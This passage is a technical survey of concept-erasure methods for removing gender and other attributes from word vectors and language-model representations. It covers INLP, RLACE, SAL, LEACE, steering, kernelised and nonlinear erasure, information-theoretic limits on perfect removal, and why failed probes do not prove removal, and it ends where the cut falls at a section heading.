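In an invented example, each word has three numbers, the first of which represents gender. "Grandmother" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), "grandfather" is (−0.6, 0, 0.8), and "babysit", already neutralised, is (0, 1, 0). The inner product of "babysit" is 0.8 with "grandmother" and 0 with "grandfather". Here ν is (0, 0.4, 0.4), so the new vectors for "grandmother" and "grandfather" are about (0.82, 0.4, 0.4) and (−0.82, 0.4, 0.4), and the inner product of "babysit" with each is 0.4.

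Equalising also removes useful differences between words. For example, "grandfather", unlike "grandmother", is also a verb meaning to exempt something from a new rule. The group offered a softer version that balances removing gender against preserving the original inner products between word vectors, but it reduced bias less.

Crowd workers judged 19 percent of the top 150 analogies stereotyped before neutralising and equalising, and 6 percent afterwards. The score on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0, and scores on two tests of word similarity changed by less than half a point. Because of the problems with analogies that Nissim and colleagues described, the drop in stereotyped analogies shows only that the search finds fewer stereotyped pairs. A classifier might still be able to detect gender from the vectors.

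### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, tested this with GloVe, a set of word vectors similar to word2vec's. They labelled the 7,500 words that leaned most towards "he" as male and the 7,500 that leaned most towards "she" as female. After they removed ten directions, one for each of the 2016 word pairs, a linear classifier still separated the two groups with 80.7 percent accuracy.

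Their own method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), uses classifiers to find the directions. Its input is a set of vectors with a label for each, and it repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept. The classifier has a weight vector u and gives each vector x the score u · x.
2. Subtract from every vector its component along u, so that x becomes x − (x · u) u / ‖u‖². All the scores are now zero. The vectors with a score of zero make up the classifier's nullspace, which gives the method its name.
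3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, and stop when it does no better than guessing.

The method produces a single matrix that performs all the subtractions at once. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100 percent to 54.4 percent after ten rounds and 49.3 percent after 35, although a small neural network could still recover gender 85.0 percent of the time. The starting accuracy means little, because the labels came from a projection of the same vectors, which a linear classifier can reproduce exactly.

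The Bias in Bios data set avoids that circularity because its gender labels do not come from the vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues represented each biography by one vector from the language model BERT and ran INLP for 300 rounds. They trained each round's classifier on people from a single randomly chosen occupation, because gender can still be predictable from the vectors among nurses, for example, even when it is not predictable across the whole data set. The root-mean-square gap between men's and women's true-positive rates across occupations fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy at predicting occupations fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent.

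### RLACE: a game between a predictor and a projection

INLP removes the direction that best predicts gender, but the best direction for predicting a concept is not generally the best one to remove. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treated the problem as a game instead. One side chooses the weights θ of a linear predictor, and the other chooses a projection P that removes k directions:

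min over θ, max over P:  Σ_n loss(y_n, θ · P x_n)

where x_n is a vector and y_n its label. The predictor's side wants the loss to be small and the projection's side wants it to be large.

When the predictor is a least-squares regression, the game has an exact solution. The direction to remove is the covariance between the vectors and the concept. This is a vector σ with one entry for each position i,

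σ_i = average of (x_i − mean of x_i)(z − mean of z)

where z is the label, for instance 1 for women and 0 for men. An entry is positive if that number tends to be higher for women. INLP would begin with the weights of the best regression, Σ⁻¹σ, where Σ is the matrix of covariances among the numbers in the vectors themselves. The two directions coincide only in special cases.

For classifiers there is no such formula, and searching for a projection is difficult because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. The group's method, RLACE, searches the larger set of all averages of projections, alternately improving the predictor and the projection. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) presents a framework that includes RLACE's objective as a special case and can handle several concepts at once.

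The group compared the two methods on BERT's vectors for the biographies:

| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for occupation | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5 percent of the time. RLACE thus hid gender from linear classifiers by removing one direction, while INLP had to remove about a hundred and lowered occupation accuracy by 7 percentage points. But RLACE narrowed the gap between men and women by only a quarter. In a version of BERT that Ravfogel and colleagues had trained further on the occupation task, it reduced the gap only from 0.123 to 0.117. They concluded that the link between predicting gender and treating people unequally is not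 clear-cut.

They also tried a popular alternative, which trains BERT itself against an adversary that predicts gender. The adversary predicted gender poorly during training, but a new classifier recovered it with more than 99 percent accuracy.

In one experiment, the group applied RLACE to the raw pixels of face photographs to remove the concept "glasses", and something like a pair of sunglasses appeared on every face. This achieved erasure, which requires only that a classifier can't predict the concept, because a classifier could no longer predict who had been wearing glasses.

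### SAL: removing covariance directly

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, used covariances instead of the game. Their method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), computes the covariance between every number in a set of labelled vectors and every number in their labels. A singular value decomposition then ranks the directions by how strongly they vary together with the concept, and SAL projects out the top k.

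On GloVe vectors, removing one direction left the accuracy for gender unchanged, while removing two brought it down to 50.2 percent. This is odd, because a concept with two values should require removing only one direction. The program probably did not subtract the averages first, in which case the top direction would mostly reflect the average of all the vectors, and gender would come second.

SAL is fast because it needs no repeated training. On one data set of tweets, it took 0.37 seconds, while INLP took 100 minutes. The task was to label tweets as positive or negative without relying on whether the writer used African American English. In the most skewed version, speakers of African American English had written 80 percent of the positive tweets. With dialect labels for only 5,000 of the 100,000 training tweets, SAL reduced the gap in true-positive rate between dialects from 0.40 to 0.17,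 while accuracy fell from 72 to 71 percent. INLP reduced the gap further, to 0.08, but accuracy fell to 57 percent, not far above guessing.

Mean projection, from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), is simpler still. It removes the direction that runs from one group's average vector to the other's. INLP did better on one test of word associations, probably because its later rounds blur the vectors rather than remove subtler traces of gender. Random projections, applied after mean projection or after the first eight rounds of INLP, worked about as well as the extra rounds.

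### Why zero covariance is enough

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains mathematically why these single projections succeed. The paper defines a set of vectors as linearly guarding a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor b + w · x achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if it is bowl-shaped as a function of the prediction, as with squared error and the usual loss for logistic regression. The paper proves that vectors linearly guard a concept exactly when the covariance between the vectors and the concept is zero.

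If women's and men's vectors have the same average, m, then the average prediction for each group is b + w · m. By Jensen's inequality, spreading predictions around their average never lowers the average of a convex loss. The predictor therefore does no better than a constant guess of b + w · m for everybody.

If the men's and women's averages differ, a constant guess is not the best possible prediction. Adding a tiny weight to the best constant guess, along the line from the men's average to the women's, raises women's scores relative to men's on average, which reduces the logistic loss. The vectors are guarded exactly when the two averages are equal.

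The link to covariance is a line of algebra. If p is the share of women and z is 1 for women and 0 for men,

Cov(x, z) = p (1 − p) (average for women − average for men)

which is zero exactly when the averages are equal.

This settles a disagreement about how many directions gender occupies. Two averages differ along a single line, so removing that one direction is always enough, and for a concept with k values, k − 1 directions are enough. INLP's developers had believed that gender occupied dozens or hundreds of directions because they kept finding new classifiers that worked.

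The guarantee applies to convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose three women have the values −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, and three men have 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average 0, yet the rule "negative means woman" is right for four of the six people. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about the AUC, which depends on how a score ranks people.

### LEACE: whiten, project, unwhiten

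Many edits bring the covariance to zero, including one that replaces every vector with the same constant. Belrose and colleagues looked for the edit that does the least damage. If an edit multiplies each vector by a matrix P and adds a constant, the covariance with the concept changes from σ to Pσ. The problem is then to

minimise the average of ‖r(x) − x‖²,  where r(x) = Px + b and Pσ = 0

Their solution, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), has three steps.

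- **Whiten.** Subtract the mean μ and multiply by W = Σ^(−1/2). Every direction now has variance 1, and directions at right angles are uncorrelated.
- **Project.** In these coordinates the covariance with the concept is Wσ. Find each vector's component along Wσ.
- **Unwhiten.** Multiply that component by W⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates, and subtract the result from the original vector.

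In symbols,

r(x) = x − W⁻¹ Q W (x − μ)

where Q is the projection onto Wσ. When the concept is a single number, as binary gender is, the formula simplifies to the version in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026):

r(x) = x − σ · [σᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [σᵀ Σ⁻¹ σ]

The numerator in brackets is the score of the best linear predictor of gender. LEACE measures gender with the predictor's weights, Σ⁻¹σ, and then subtracts along the covariance, σ. A regression-based INLP round uses Σ⁻¹σ for both steps, and SAL uses σ for both.

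No edit can do less damage. Each number in the original vector can be written as a weighted sum of the whitened coordinates, one of which lies along Wσ. The condition Pσ = 0 forces the weight on that coordinate to zero. The other coordinates have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so changing one of their weights by a adds a² to the average squared change, which is therefore smallest when those weights stay the same.

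The condition Pσ = 0 determines which direction the edit must remove, but not which line or plane the edited points land on. LEACE uses the one that moves the points least on average. Earlier researchers had assumed that the best edit is an orthogonal projection, because it moves each point to the nearest point on a given line or plane, but a different line or plane can be closer to the data.

### A worked example

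Suppose each vector has two uncorrelated components with variances 4 and 1, so Σ = diag(4, 1). Half the vectors belong to women, with label 1, and half to men, with label −1. If the vectors have mean zero overall and their covariance with the label is σ = (0.6, 0.3), then the mean vector is (0.6, 0.3) for women and (−0.6, −0.3) for men.

Whitening halves the first number and leaves the second alone, so W = diag(½, 1) and Wσ = (0.3, 0.3). The projection onto that direction is

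Q = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]]

Unwhitening gives W⁻¹QW = [[0.5, 1], [0.25, 0.5]], and subtracting this from the identity matrix gives LEACE's P. The table compares P with the orthogonal projection that removes σ and with one round of INLP based on least-squares regression.

| Method | Matrix P | Covariance left, Pσ | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | [[0.5, −1], [−0.25, 0.5]] | (0, 0) | 2.5 |
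| Orthogonal projection | [[0.2, −0.4], [−0.4, 0.8]] | (0, 0) | 3.4 |
| INLP, one round | [[0.8, −0.4], [−0.4, 0.2]] | (0.36, −0.18) | 1.6 |

One can check the first two changes with the points (2, 0) and (0, 1), each one standard deviation from the mean along its axis. LEACE sends (2, 0) to (1, −0.5) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0.5), a squared change of 1.25 for each. The orthogonal projection sends (2, 0) to (0.4, −0.8), a squared change of 3.2, but moves (0, 1) much less, with a squared change of 0.2. Most of the projection's change comes from the first axis, where the vectors vary most.

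INLP changes the vectors least in its first round, but they still contain information about gender. A second round would have to remove the only remaining dimension, making every vector zero and bringing the total change to 5.

### LEACE on gender in BERT

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's vectors for the biographies. After LEACE removed a single direction, logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance. Fitting LEACE was about a hundred times faster than fitting RLACE. Accuracy at predicting occupations fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The true-positive-rate gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

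When the researchers refitted the occupation classifier to the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1 percent, but the gap also rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the reduction. The theorem allows this because guardedness makes a linear classifier's average score the same for women and men over the whole data set, while the gap compares women and men within one occupation, where the averages can still differ.

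Changing the vectors as little as possible on average can still lose a particular fact. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) points out that LEACE's guarantee does not assume that performance on an unrelated task can always be preserved. SPLINCE, a later variant of LEACE, also requires the vectors to keep their covariance with a chosen task.

### Steering as a form of erasure

To steer a language model, researchers change its internal vectors while it generates text. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, proved that one common way of doing this is a special case of LEACE. The procedure averages the internal vectors for text that contains a concept, subtracts the average for text without it, and scales the difference to length 1. This gives a steering vector s. To erase the concept, it changes each internal vector h to

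h − (h · s) s

LEACE gives the same result if the vectors have mean zero and their covariance matrix is the identity. Both μ and Σ⁻¹ then drop out of its formula, which leaves x − σ (σ · x) / ‖σ‖². Because σ is a multiple of the difference between the two averages, σ / ‖σ‖ equals s.

The internal vectors of real models rarely have such a simple covariance. Steering still brings their covariance with the concept to zero, because it removes σ, but it changes the vectors more than necessary. In the worked example, steering is the orthogonal projection, and it changes the vectors by 3.4 when 2.5 would be enough.

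The result does not cover steering that adds the same vector to every representation, as Fuentes and Mueller did in their hiring experiment. Adding a constant moves both groups' averages by the same amount, so the difference between them, and therefore the covariance, does not change. This kind of steering can change a model's behaviour, but it removes no information from the representations.

One can also vary the strength of the edit by subtracting β (h · s) s. A β of 1 erases the concept, and a smaller β weakens it. Shao and colleagues tried a similar partial edit with SAL so that an existing classifier could keep working without retraining, but they warned that an adversary could undo it. A β of 2 reverses the concept, which would be no improvement for a stereotype, since a "nurse" vector that leaned female would now lean male.

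Reversal can replace one concept with another, but it also replaces the second with the first. When Gaintseva and colleagues used it to turn horses into motorcycles in an image generator, it also turned motorcycles into horses. Their method, MidSteer, requires the new covariance with "horse" to equal the old covariance with "motorcycle". It replaced horses about as well as reversal did, without changing the motorcycles. In a language model, MidSteer reduced a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, while the reversing version of LEACE reduced it only to 0.344.

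The link between steering and erasure has a nonlinear counterpart. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses one network to remove a concept from a vector and another to rebuild the vector from what is left and a given value of the concept. Supplying a different value steers the model. If the removal and rebuilding are both perfect and a mild further assumption holds, steering changes only the concept.

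### Labels, a linear concept and a layer

All of these methods need a person to specify the concept. The 2016 algorithm needs pairs of words and a list of words to leave alone. INLP, RLACE, SAL and LEACE need a label for each training vector but none afterwards, so a system can apply the finished edit to people whose gender is unknown. If labels are also available at that stage, a variant called Oracle LEACE can make an even smaller change. For steering, Gaintseva and colleagues estimated the covariance with each concept from 1,000 examples and the general covariance matrix from 50,000. In every case, the guarantee holds only as far as the labelled examples resemble the vectors the system processes later.

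The concept must also be one that linear methods can capture, and it must not occupy too many of the representation's directions. Erasing binary gender removes only one direction. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the concept is a long list of numbers that covaries with every direction of the representation. In that case, the only edit that satisfies LEACE's condition is to set the whole representation to zero.

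Finally, whoever applies the method has to choose which layer to edit. For a linear classifier on top of BERT, the natural choice is the last layer, because no nonlinear step follows it that could recover the concept. Editing an earlier layer is riskier because later layers may recover the concept. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* used LEACE to remove a measure of spatial extent from the model's internal vectors. After one more attention step, a linear probe could read the measure almost as well as before the edit, because the edited vectors still contained information from which the model could compute it again.

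Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. It must go from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive. They used it to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from language models of up to 30 billion parameters. They measured the damage in bits per byte of text, where a lower figure means better prediction. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, the figure rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relies on part-of-speech information, but using SAL alone would have overstated how much.

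During scrubbing, LEACE can make some vectors longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. Over many layers, the lengths sometimes grew without limit until the model failed. Mixing in some of SAL's projection wherever LEACE would have increased the overall variance fixed this. The mixture still satisfies Pσ = 0, so it erases the concept as fully as LEACE does, though with less precision.

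## What linear removal leaves behind, and nonlinear removal

LEACE guarantees that no linear probe can predict the concept, but a nonlinear probe may still succeed. Researchers knew well before LEACE that removal was incomplete, because the earliest methods left enough information for a program to sort words by their old gender association without any labels. Newer methods try to hide a concept from nonlinear probes too, but they usually lose more of the information that the model needs.

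### Words that still cluster

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that words still clustered largely by their old gender leanings in two sets of word vectors that other researchers had debiased. The first was the neutralised word2vec set of Bolukbasi and colleagues. The second was GN-GloVe, whose training concentrates gender in the last number of each vector, which users can then drop. Gonen and Goldberg excluded words that are gendered by definition and took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" before debiasing and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she". They then split these words into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points by position alone. The clusters matched the old leanings for 92.5 percent of the word2vec words, compared with 99.9 percent before debiasing, and for 85.6 percent of the GN-GloVe words, compared with 100 percent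 for ordinary GloVe.

They also trained a classifier that can draw curved boundaries. It learned from 1,000 strongly leaning words and then predicted the original leaning of 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 88.9 percent on the debiased word2vec vectors (98.3 percent before debiasing) and 96.5 percent on GN-GloVe (98.7 percent for ordinary GloVe).

This happens because debiasing changes how a neutral word relates to "he" and "she" but hardly changes how neutral words relate to each other. "Nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg therefore proposed measuring a word's bias by the share of its nearest neighbours that leaned male or female before debiasing. For occupations in word2vec, the correlation between this measure and the original leaning fell only from 0.747 to 0.606. They worried that a program for screening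 CVs could learn to prefer one set of stereotyped words to another, even if its input contained no pronouns.

The accuracies apply to the most strongly gendered words and may be lower for less strongly gendered ones. Part of the remaining gender information was still linear, since k-means with two clusters separates the words with a flat boundary. INLP and LEACE can remove that part, but they leave information that a curved boundary can pick up, which is why a small neural network could still recover gender after INLP.

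### Equal averages, different shapes

If women's vectors lie on the outer ring of a dartboard and men's lie in the bull's-eye, both groups have their average at the centre. The covariance between the vectors and gender is therefore zero, so LEACE changes nothing. A circle drawn between the ring and the bull's-eye would still separate the groups, though no straight line could.

Suppose four women are at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), and four men are at (0.5, 0), (−0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). The squared distance from the centre, x₁² + x₂², is 4 for every woman and 0.25 for every man. If this squared distance is added to each vector as a third coordinate, the groups differ along a straight axis, and a linear method can find and remove the difference.

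### Kernelised erasure

A kernel does this kind of lifting without computing the extra numbers explicitly. The kernel function κ gives the inner product of two vectors after a fixed nonlinear map Φ takes them into a larger space, so κ(x, y) = Φ(x) · Φ(y). The polynomial kernel (γ x · y + α)^d corresponds to products and powers of the original numbers up to degree d. The Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − y‖²) corresponds to infinitely many features.

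In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) applied RLACE's game in this larger space, with the predictor and the projection both working on Φ(x) instead of x. A system that expects ordinary vectors cannot use the lifted ones, so they then trained a neural network to produce ordinary vectors whose lifted versions resemble the projected ones.

They tested the method on gender in GloVe vectors. Before erasure, classifiers predicted gender with more than 99 percent accuracy with every kernel. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier using the same kernel with the same settings averaged 59 percent, but one using a polynomial kernel with different settings still reached 98 percent. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97 percent whichever kernel they had used for erasure, and mixing several kernels gave no better protection.

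Protection against one kernel may not hold against another, because each kernel, and each setting of its parameters, emphasises different features. In the dartboard example, suppose an edit leaves all the women at distance 2 from the centre, half the men at the centre, and the other half at distance 2.83, with everyone spread evenly around the board. The average squared distance is 4 for both groups, so by the argument behind LEACE, a classifier that is linear in squares and products can do no better than a constant guess. But the average fourth power of the distance is 16 for women and 32 for men, so a kernel that includes fourth powers still reveals gender.

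The method slightly lowered the correlation between the vectors' word similarities and human judgements, from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. On Bias in Bios, it lowered accuracy at predicting occupations from 76.9 to 74.2 percent. But a simple neural network could still predict gender from the edited GloVe vectors almost perfectly, so these small losses are weak evidence of how much full removal would reduce performance.

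### Matching whole distributions

If women's and men's vectors follow the same distribution, no classifier of any kind can tell the groups apart. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, aimed for this directly with a method called LEOPARD. It searches for a projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the groups:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) among women + average k(x, x′) among men − 2 × average k(x, x′) between women and men

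where k is a Gaussian kernel. If the groups overlap completely, a woman's vector is on average as similar to a man's as to another woman's, and the three terms cancel. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The better version of LEOPARD applies a form of LEACE first, because the search alone struggles to remove strong linear differences.

The user chooses how many dimensions the projection keeps. BERT's vectors for the biographies in Bias in Bios have 768 dimensions. With 150 left, a neural network predicted gender with 55.9 percent accuracy, close to the 53.5 percent from guessing, while occupation accuracy fell from 80.0 to 65.5 percent. With 50 left, gender and occupation accuracy were both 54.1 percent. The loss is large because a projection can only delete whole directions. In the dartboard example, it would have to delete both axes, which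 would also remove everything else the vectors contained.

A milder setting still made occupation classifiers fairer. With 250 dimensions, the root-mean-square gap between women's and men's true-positive rates fell from 0.156 to 0.106, and the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.84 to 0.13. However, accuracy also fell, from 79.5 to 70.1 percent.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, replaced the projection with a neural network that can reshape the vectors. Their measure of dependence is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It looks for smooth functions of the vector that covary with functions of the label, and adds up the squares of those covariances. Its estimate from n examples is

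HSIC = (1/n²) trace(K H L H)

where K lists the kernel similarity of every pair of vectors, L does the same for the labels, and H subtracts the averages. With a suitable kernel, the true HSIC is zero exactly when vector and label are independent.

Obliviator trains the network to lower the HSIC between the new vector and gender while raising the HSIC between the new vector and the original one. If occupation labels are available, it also raises the HSIC with occupation. After each round, a second step selects functions of the new vector that covary with the information to be kept but not with gender, and passes them to the next round. Obliviator differs from kernelised erasure mainly in applying its kernel to the finished vector, so it penalises gender information that an adversary could recover with a further nonlinear step.

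In tests on Bias in Bios, the best earlier method left gender accuracy 8 points above chance with ordinary BERT and 14 points above with a version further trained on occupations. Obliviator brought it down to about chance for both. How much occupation accuracy fell depended on the model. With vectors from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and with occupation labels, it fell only mildly. Akbari and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the trade-off between removing gender and preserving occupation comes from how a particular model mixes the two, and not necessarily from a link between them in the world. The trade-off also depends on the data, and in a separate test on tweets it worsened as the researchers made the link between dialect and sentiment in the sample more lopsided.

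### Edits that stay near natural vectors

Vectors computed from real text occupy only a small part of the space, which researchers often picture as a curved surface, or manifold. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, propose that an edit does less damage to other concepts if it moves a vector along this surface instead of off it. Their method repeats three steps:

1. For each vector, find its nearest neighbours among the unedited vectors, and compute the main directions in which those neighbours differ. These directions approximate the surface nearby.
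2. Use a small neural network that predicts the concept to find the change that would most affect its prediction, and keep only the part of that change that runs along the surface.
3. Reduce the vector's component in the resulting direction, moving it by no more than a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

The program retrains the network every eight rounds because removing the most obvious trace of a concept can expose another. The strongest version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and then removes the largest differences between the groups' covariance matrices, which would include the difference in spread between the ring and the bull's-eye.

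The group tested gender removal on biographies with 13 language models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They limited how far occupation accuracy could fall and compared how much gender information remained. With a limit of 5 percentage points, MANCE++ reduced a neural-network probe's accuracy to within half a point of chance for 12 of the 13 models. With a limit of 1 point, it did so for 3 models. Obliviator did not reach that level for any model under either limit. Across gender and two other concepts, a version that could move vectors in any direction left 6 to 10 points of leakage, compared with 0 to 1.6 for MANCE++. This supports staying near the surface, but the unconstrained version also had no limit on how far each vector could move, so the comparison can't show how much each constraint contributed.

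Several features of the evaluation favour low leakage figures. An iterative method produces a series of edits, and for each limit the researchers reported the edit whose test accuracy was closest to chance. The probe that measured leakage was a small neural network, the kind of classifier MANCE trains against, and it was trained on only 7,200 examples. The comparison with Obliviator is also unclear in places, because Obliviator stayed within the 1-point limit in 13 of 39 cases according to one table and in all 39 according to another.

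### Removing gender and rebuilding the rest

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* criticises Obliviator's way of preserving information. Multiplying every vector by a tiny number loses nothing, since one can multiply back, yet with a fixed kernel it drives HSIC towards zero. A high HSIC with the original vector is therefore an unreliable sign that information has survived. The paper instead checks this with the rebuilding network that it also uses for steering. It minimises

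average ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ HSIC(e(x), c)

where e(x) is the erased vector, c is the person's gender and d is the network that rebuilds x. Because d receives gender separately, e(x) doesn't need to contain it. A larger λ puts more weight on removal.

The table compares results for BERT's vectors on Bias in Bios. FaRM and KRaM are earlier methods that train neural networks to spread out the vectors within each group.

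| Method | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator | about 56% | about 56% | *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* |
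| Obliviator with occupation labels | about 56% | about 61% | *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* |
| Removing and rebuilding | about 56% | about 74% | *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* |

Each paper trained its own probes, so small differences between their figures mean little. But the rebuilding method's 13-point lead over Obliviator with occupation labels is large, especially as the rebuilding method uses no such labels. It also did better on three other models. With DeepSeek's vectors, it kept occupation accuracy at 76.3 percent while gender accuracy was about 57 percent. With LLaMA's, it kept occupation accuracy at about 81 percent, but gender accuracy was still about 63 percent, so removal was far from complete.

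The paper proves that perfect rebuilding together with perfect independence from gender would keep as much information as possible. The proof assumes that each vector combines gender with a remainder that is independent of gender. This is not true of biographies, because the remainder includes occupation, and women and men differ in their occupations. In a simulation, the researchers gradually made one component of the remainder depend on the concept. As the dependence grew, the method lost more of that component but kept the others, and probes for the concept stayed at chance throughout.

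### How much can survive perfect removal

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information any method could keep. It measures information in bits. The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about which vector X one has, and the mutual information I(Z; X) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once one knows the erased vector Z. Let A be gender. Because Z depends on A only through X,

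I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A)

Perfect erasure means that I(Z; A) = 0. The other term cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains about X when gender is known, so

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The unavoidable loss is H(X) − H(X | A), which equals I(X; A), the information the vectors originally held about gender. For a concept with two values, that is at most one bit.

In an invented example, four equally likely vectors represent a female surgeon, a female nurse, a male surgeon and a male nurse. Mapping both surgeons to z₁ and both nurses to z₂ removes gender and keeps one of the two bits, which is the limit. Mapping the female surgeon and the male nurse to z₁, and the other two to z₂, also removes gender and keeps one bit, but z₁ and z₂ then contain no information about occupation. Because the limit depends only on how many bits are kept, a method can reach it and still be useless for a particular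 task.

The limit can be reached if the groups' distributions are the same apart from the order of their entries, as in the example, where each group has two vectors with probability one half each. If 90 percent of the men are surgeons and the women are still evenly divided, no one-to-one matching gives both groups the same distribution. The paper's method then assigns some vectors at random. It could send all female surgeons to z₁ and all female nurses to z₂, but split the male surgeons so that half of all men go to each vector. This keeps about 0.55 bits, below the limit of 0.73.

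With equal numbers of women and men, someone who reads z₁ as "surgeon" and z₂ as "nurse" would be right about 80 percent of people. No classifier that uses only gender-free vectors could do better, because it has to label the same share of women as of men "surgeon". This qualifies Akbari and colleagues' conclusion about the source of the trade-off. A better model can reduce the accuracy lost to removal, but where women and men have different occupations, some loss remains whatever the model.

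The theory also assumes that the possible vectors form a finite list with known probabilities, and that no vector occurs in both groups. A fixed vocabulary of word vectors comes close to this, but a new biography will usually have a vector that is not on the list. The method works by making probabilities match exactly, so any error in them can leave a trace of gender. In synthetic data with a known list, the method removed the concept completely. For real data, the researchers had to estimate the probabilities from samples, which is hard in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. When they removed gender from GloVe and religion from OpenAI's text embeddings, their method leaked less than earlier ones, but the guarantee no longer applied.

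*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends the theory to continuous vectors. The method gives each group its own reversible transformation, which reshapes the group's vectors step by step towards a common bell-shaped distribution. To choose between the transformations, it must predict a person's gender from the vector. The theory assumes this prediction is perfect, but real groups overlap, so the method applies the wrong transformation to some people's vectors. Despite this, on Bias in Bios, probes predicted gender about as well as guessing would, and occupation accuracy was 70.2 percent. On GloVe, MUtE kept only 19 percent of each word's closest neighbours, though FaRM and KRaM kept fewer.

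### Why a failed probe is not proof of removal

A successful probe sets a lower bound on the information in a representation, as *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) notes, provided one compares its accuracy with a suitable baseline. Failure doesn't set an upper bound, because the probe may be the wrong kind of classifier or may have had too few examples or too little training.

In the kernel experiments, a sigmoid-kernel classifier predicted gender with more than 99 percent accuracy from the original GloVe vectors but only 49 percent from the edited ones. On the same edited vectors, a linear classifier was about 55 percent accurate and a small neural network 97 percent. Anyone who had tried only the sigmoid kernel would have wrongly concluded that gender was gone.

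Different measures can also rank the same methods differently. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's tests on Bias in Bios, accuracy in predicting gender was higher after FaRM (58.8 percent) than after LEOPARD with 50 dimensions (54.1 percent), which suggests that LEOPARD removed more. But description length, which reflects how much effort a probe needs to predict the concept, was also higher after FaRM (237 kilobits) than after LEOPARD (194 kilobits). This suggests that gender was harder to extract after FaRM.

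Measuring dependence directly does not prove removal either. Computed on the full distributions, HSIC and MMD are zero only under independence, but researchers estimate them from samples, and a small estimate does not show that the true value is zero. The scaling problem applies here too, because with a fixed kernel an encoder could lower its HSIC with gender just by shrinking the vectors, without removing any information. Adjusting the kernel to the typical distance between vectors, as *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* does in its simulation, prevents this failure.

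Evidence that a concept has been erased is more convincing when several new classifiers fail to recover it, especially if they are of kinds not used in the erasure and had plenty of training data. Akbari and colleagues, for example, tried various nonlinear classifiers and reported the highest accuracy. Even when every classifier fails, this shows only that those classifiers did not recover the concept. Measurements of what survives are similarly limited to the concepts tested, as Avitan and colleagues point out about their own, so good occupation accuracy does not show that an edit preserved anything else in a biography.

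## Removing a stereotype while keeping related facts

Removing gender from vector representations of biographies makes it harder to tell a surgeon from a nurse, because gender and occupation are correlated. If most surgeons in the data are men, the average surgeon's vector differs from the average nurse's partly along the direction that separates men from women. An edit that closes the gap between men and women also narrows the gap between surgeons and nurses. LEACE changes the vectors as little as possible overall, but its formula doesn't include occupation, so it doesn't protect the differences an occupation classifier needs. Other methods specify which information to keep as well as which to remove.

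### Giving gender its own place in the vector

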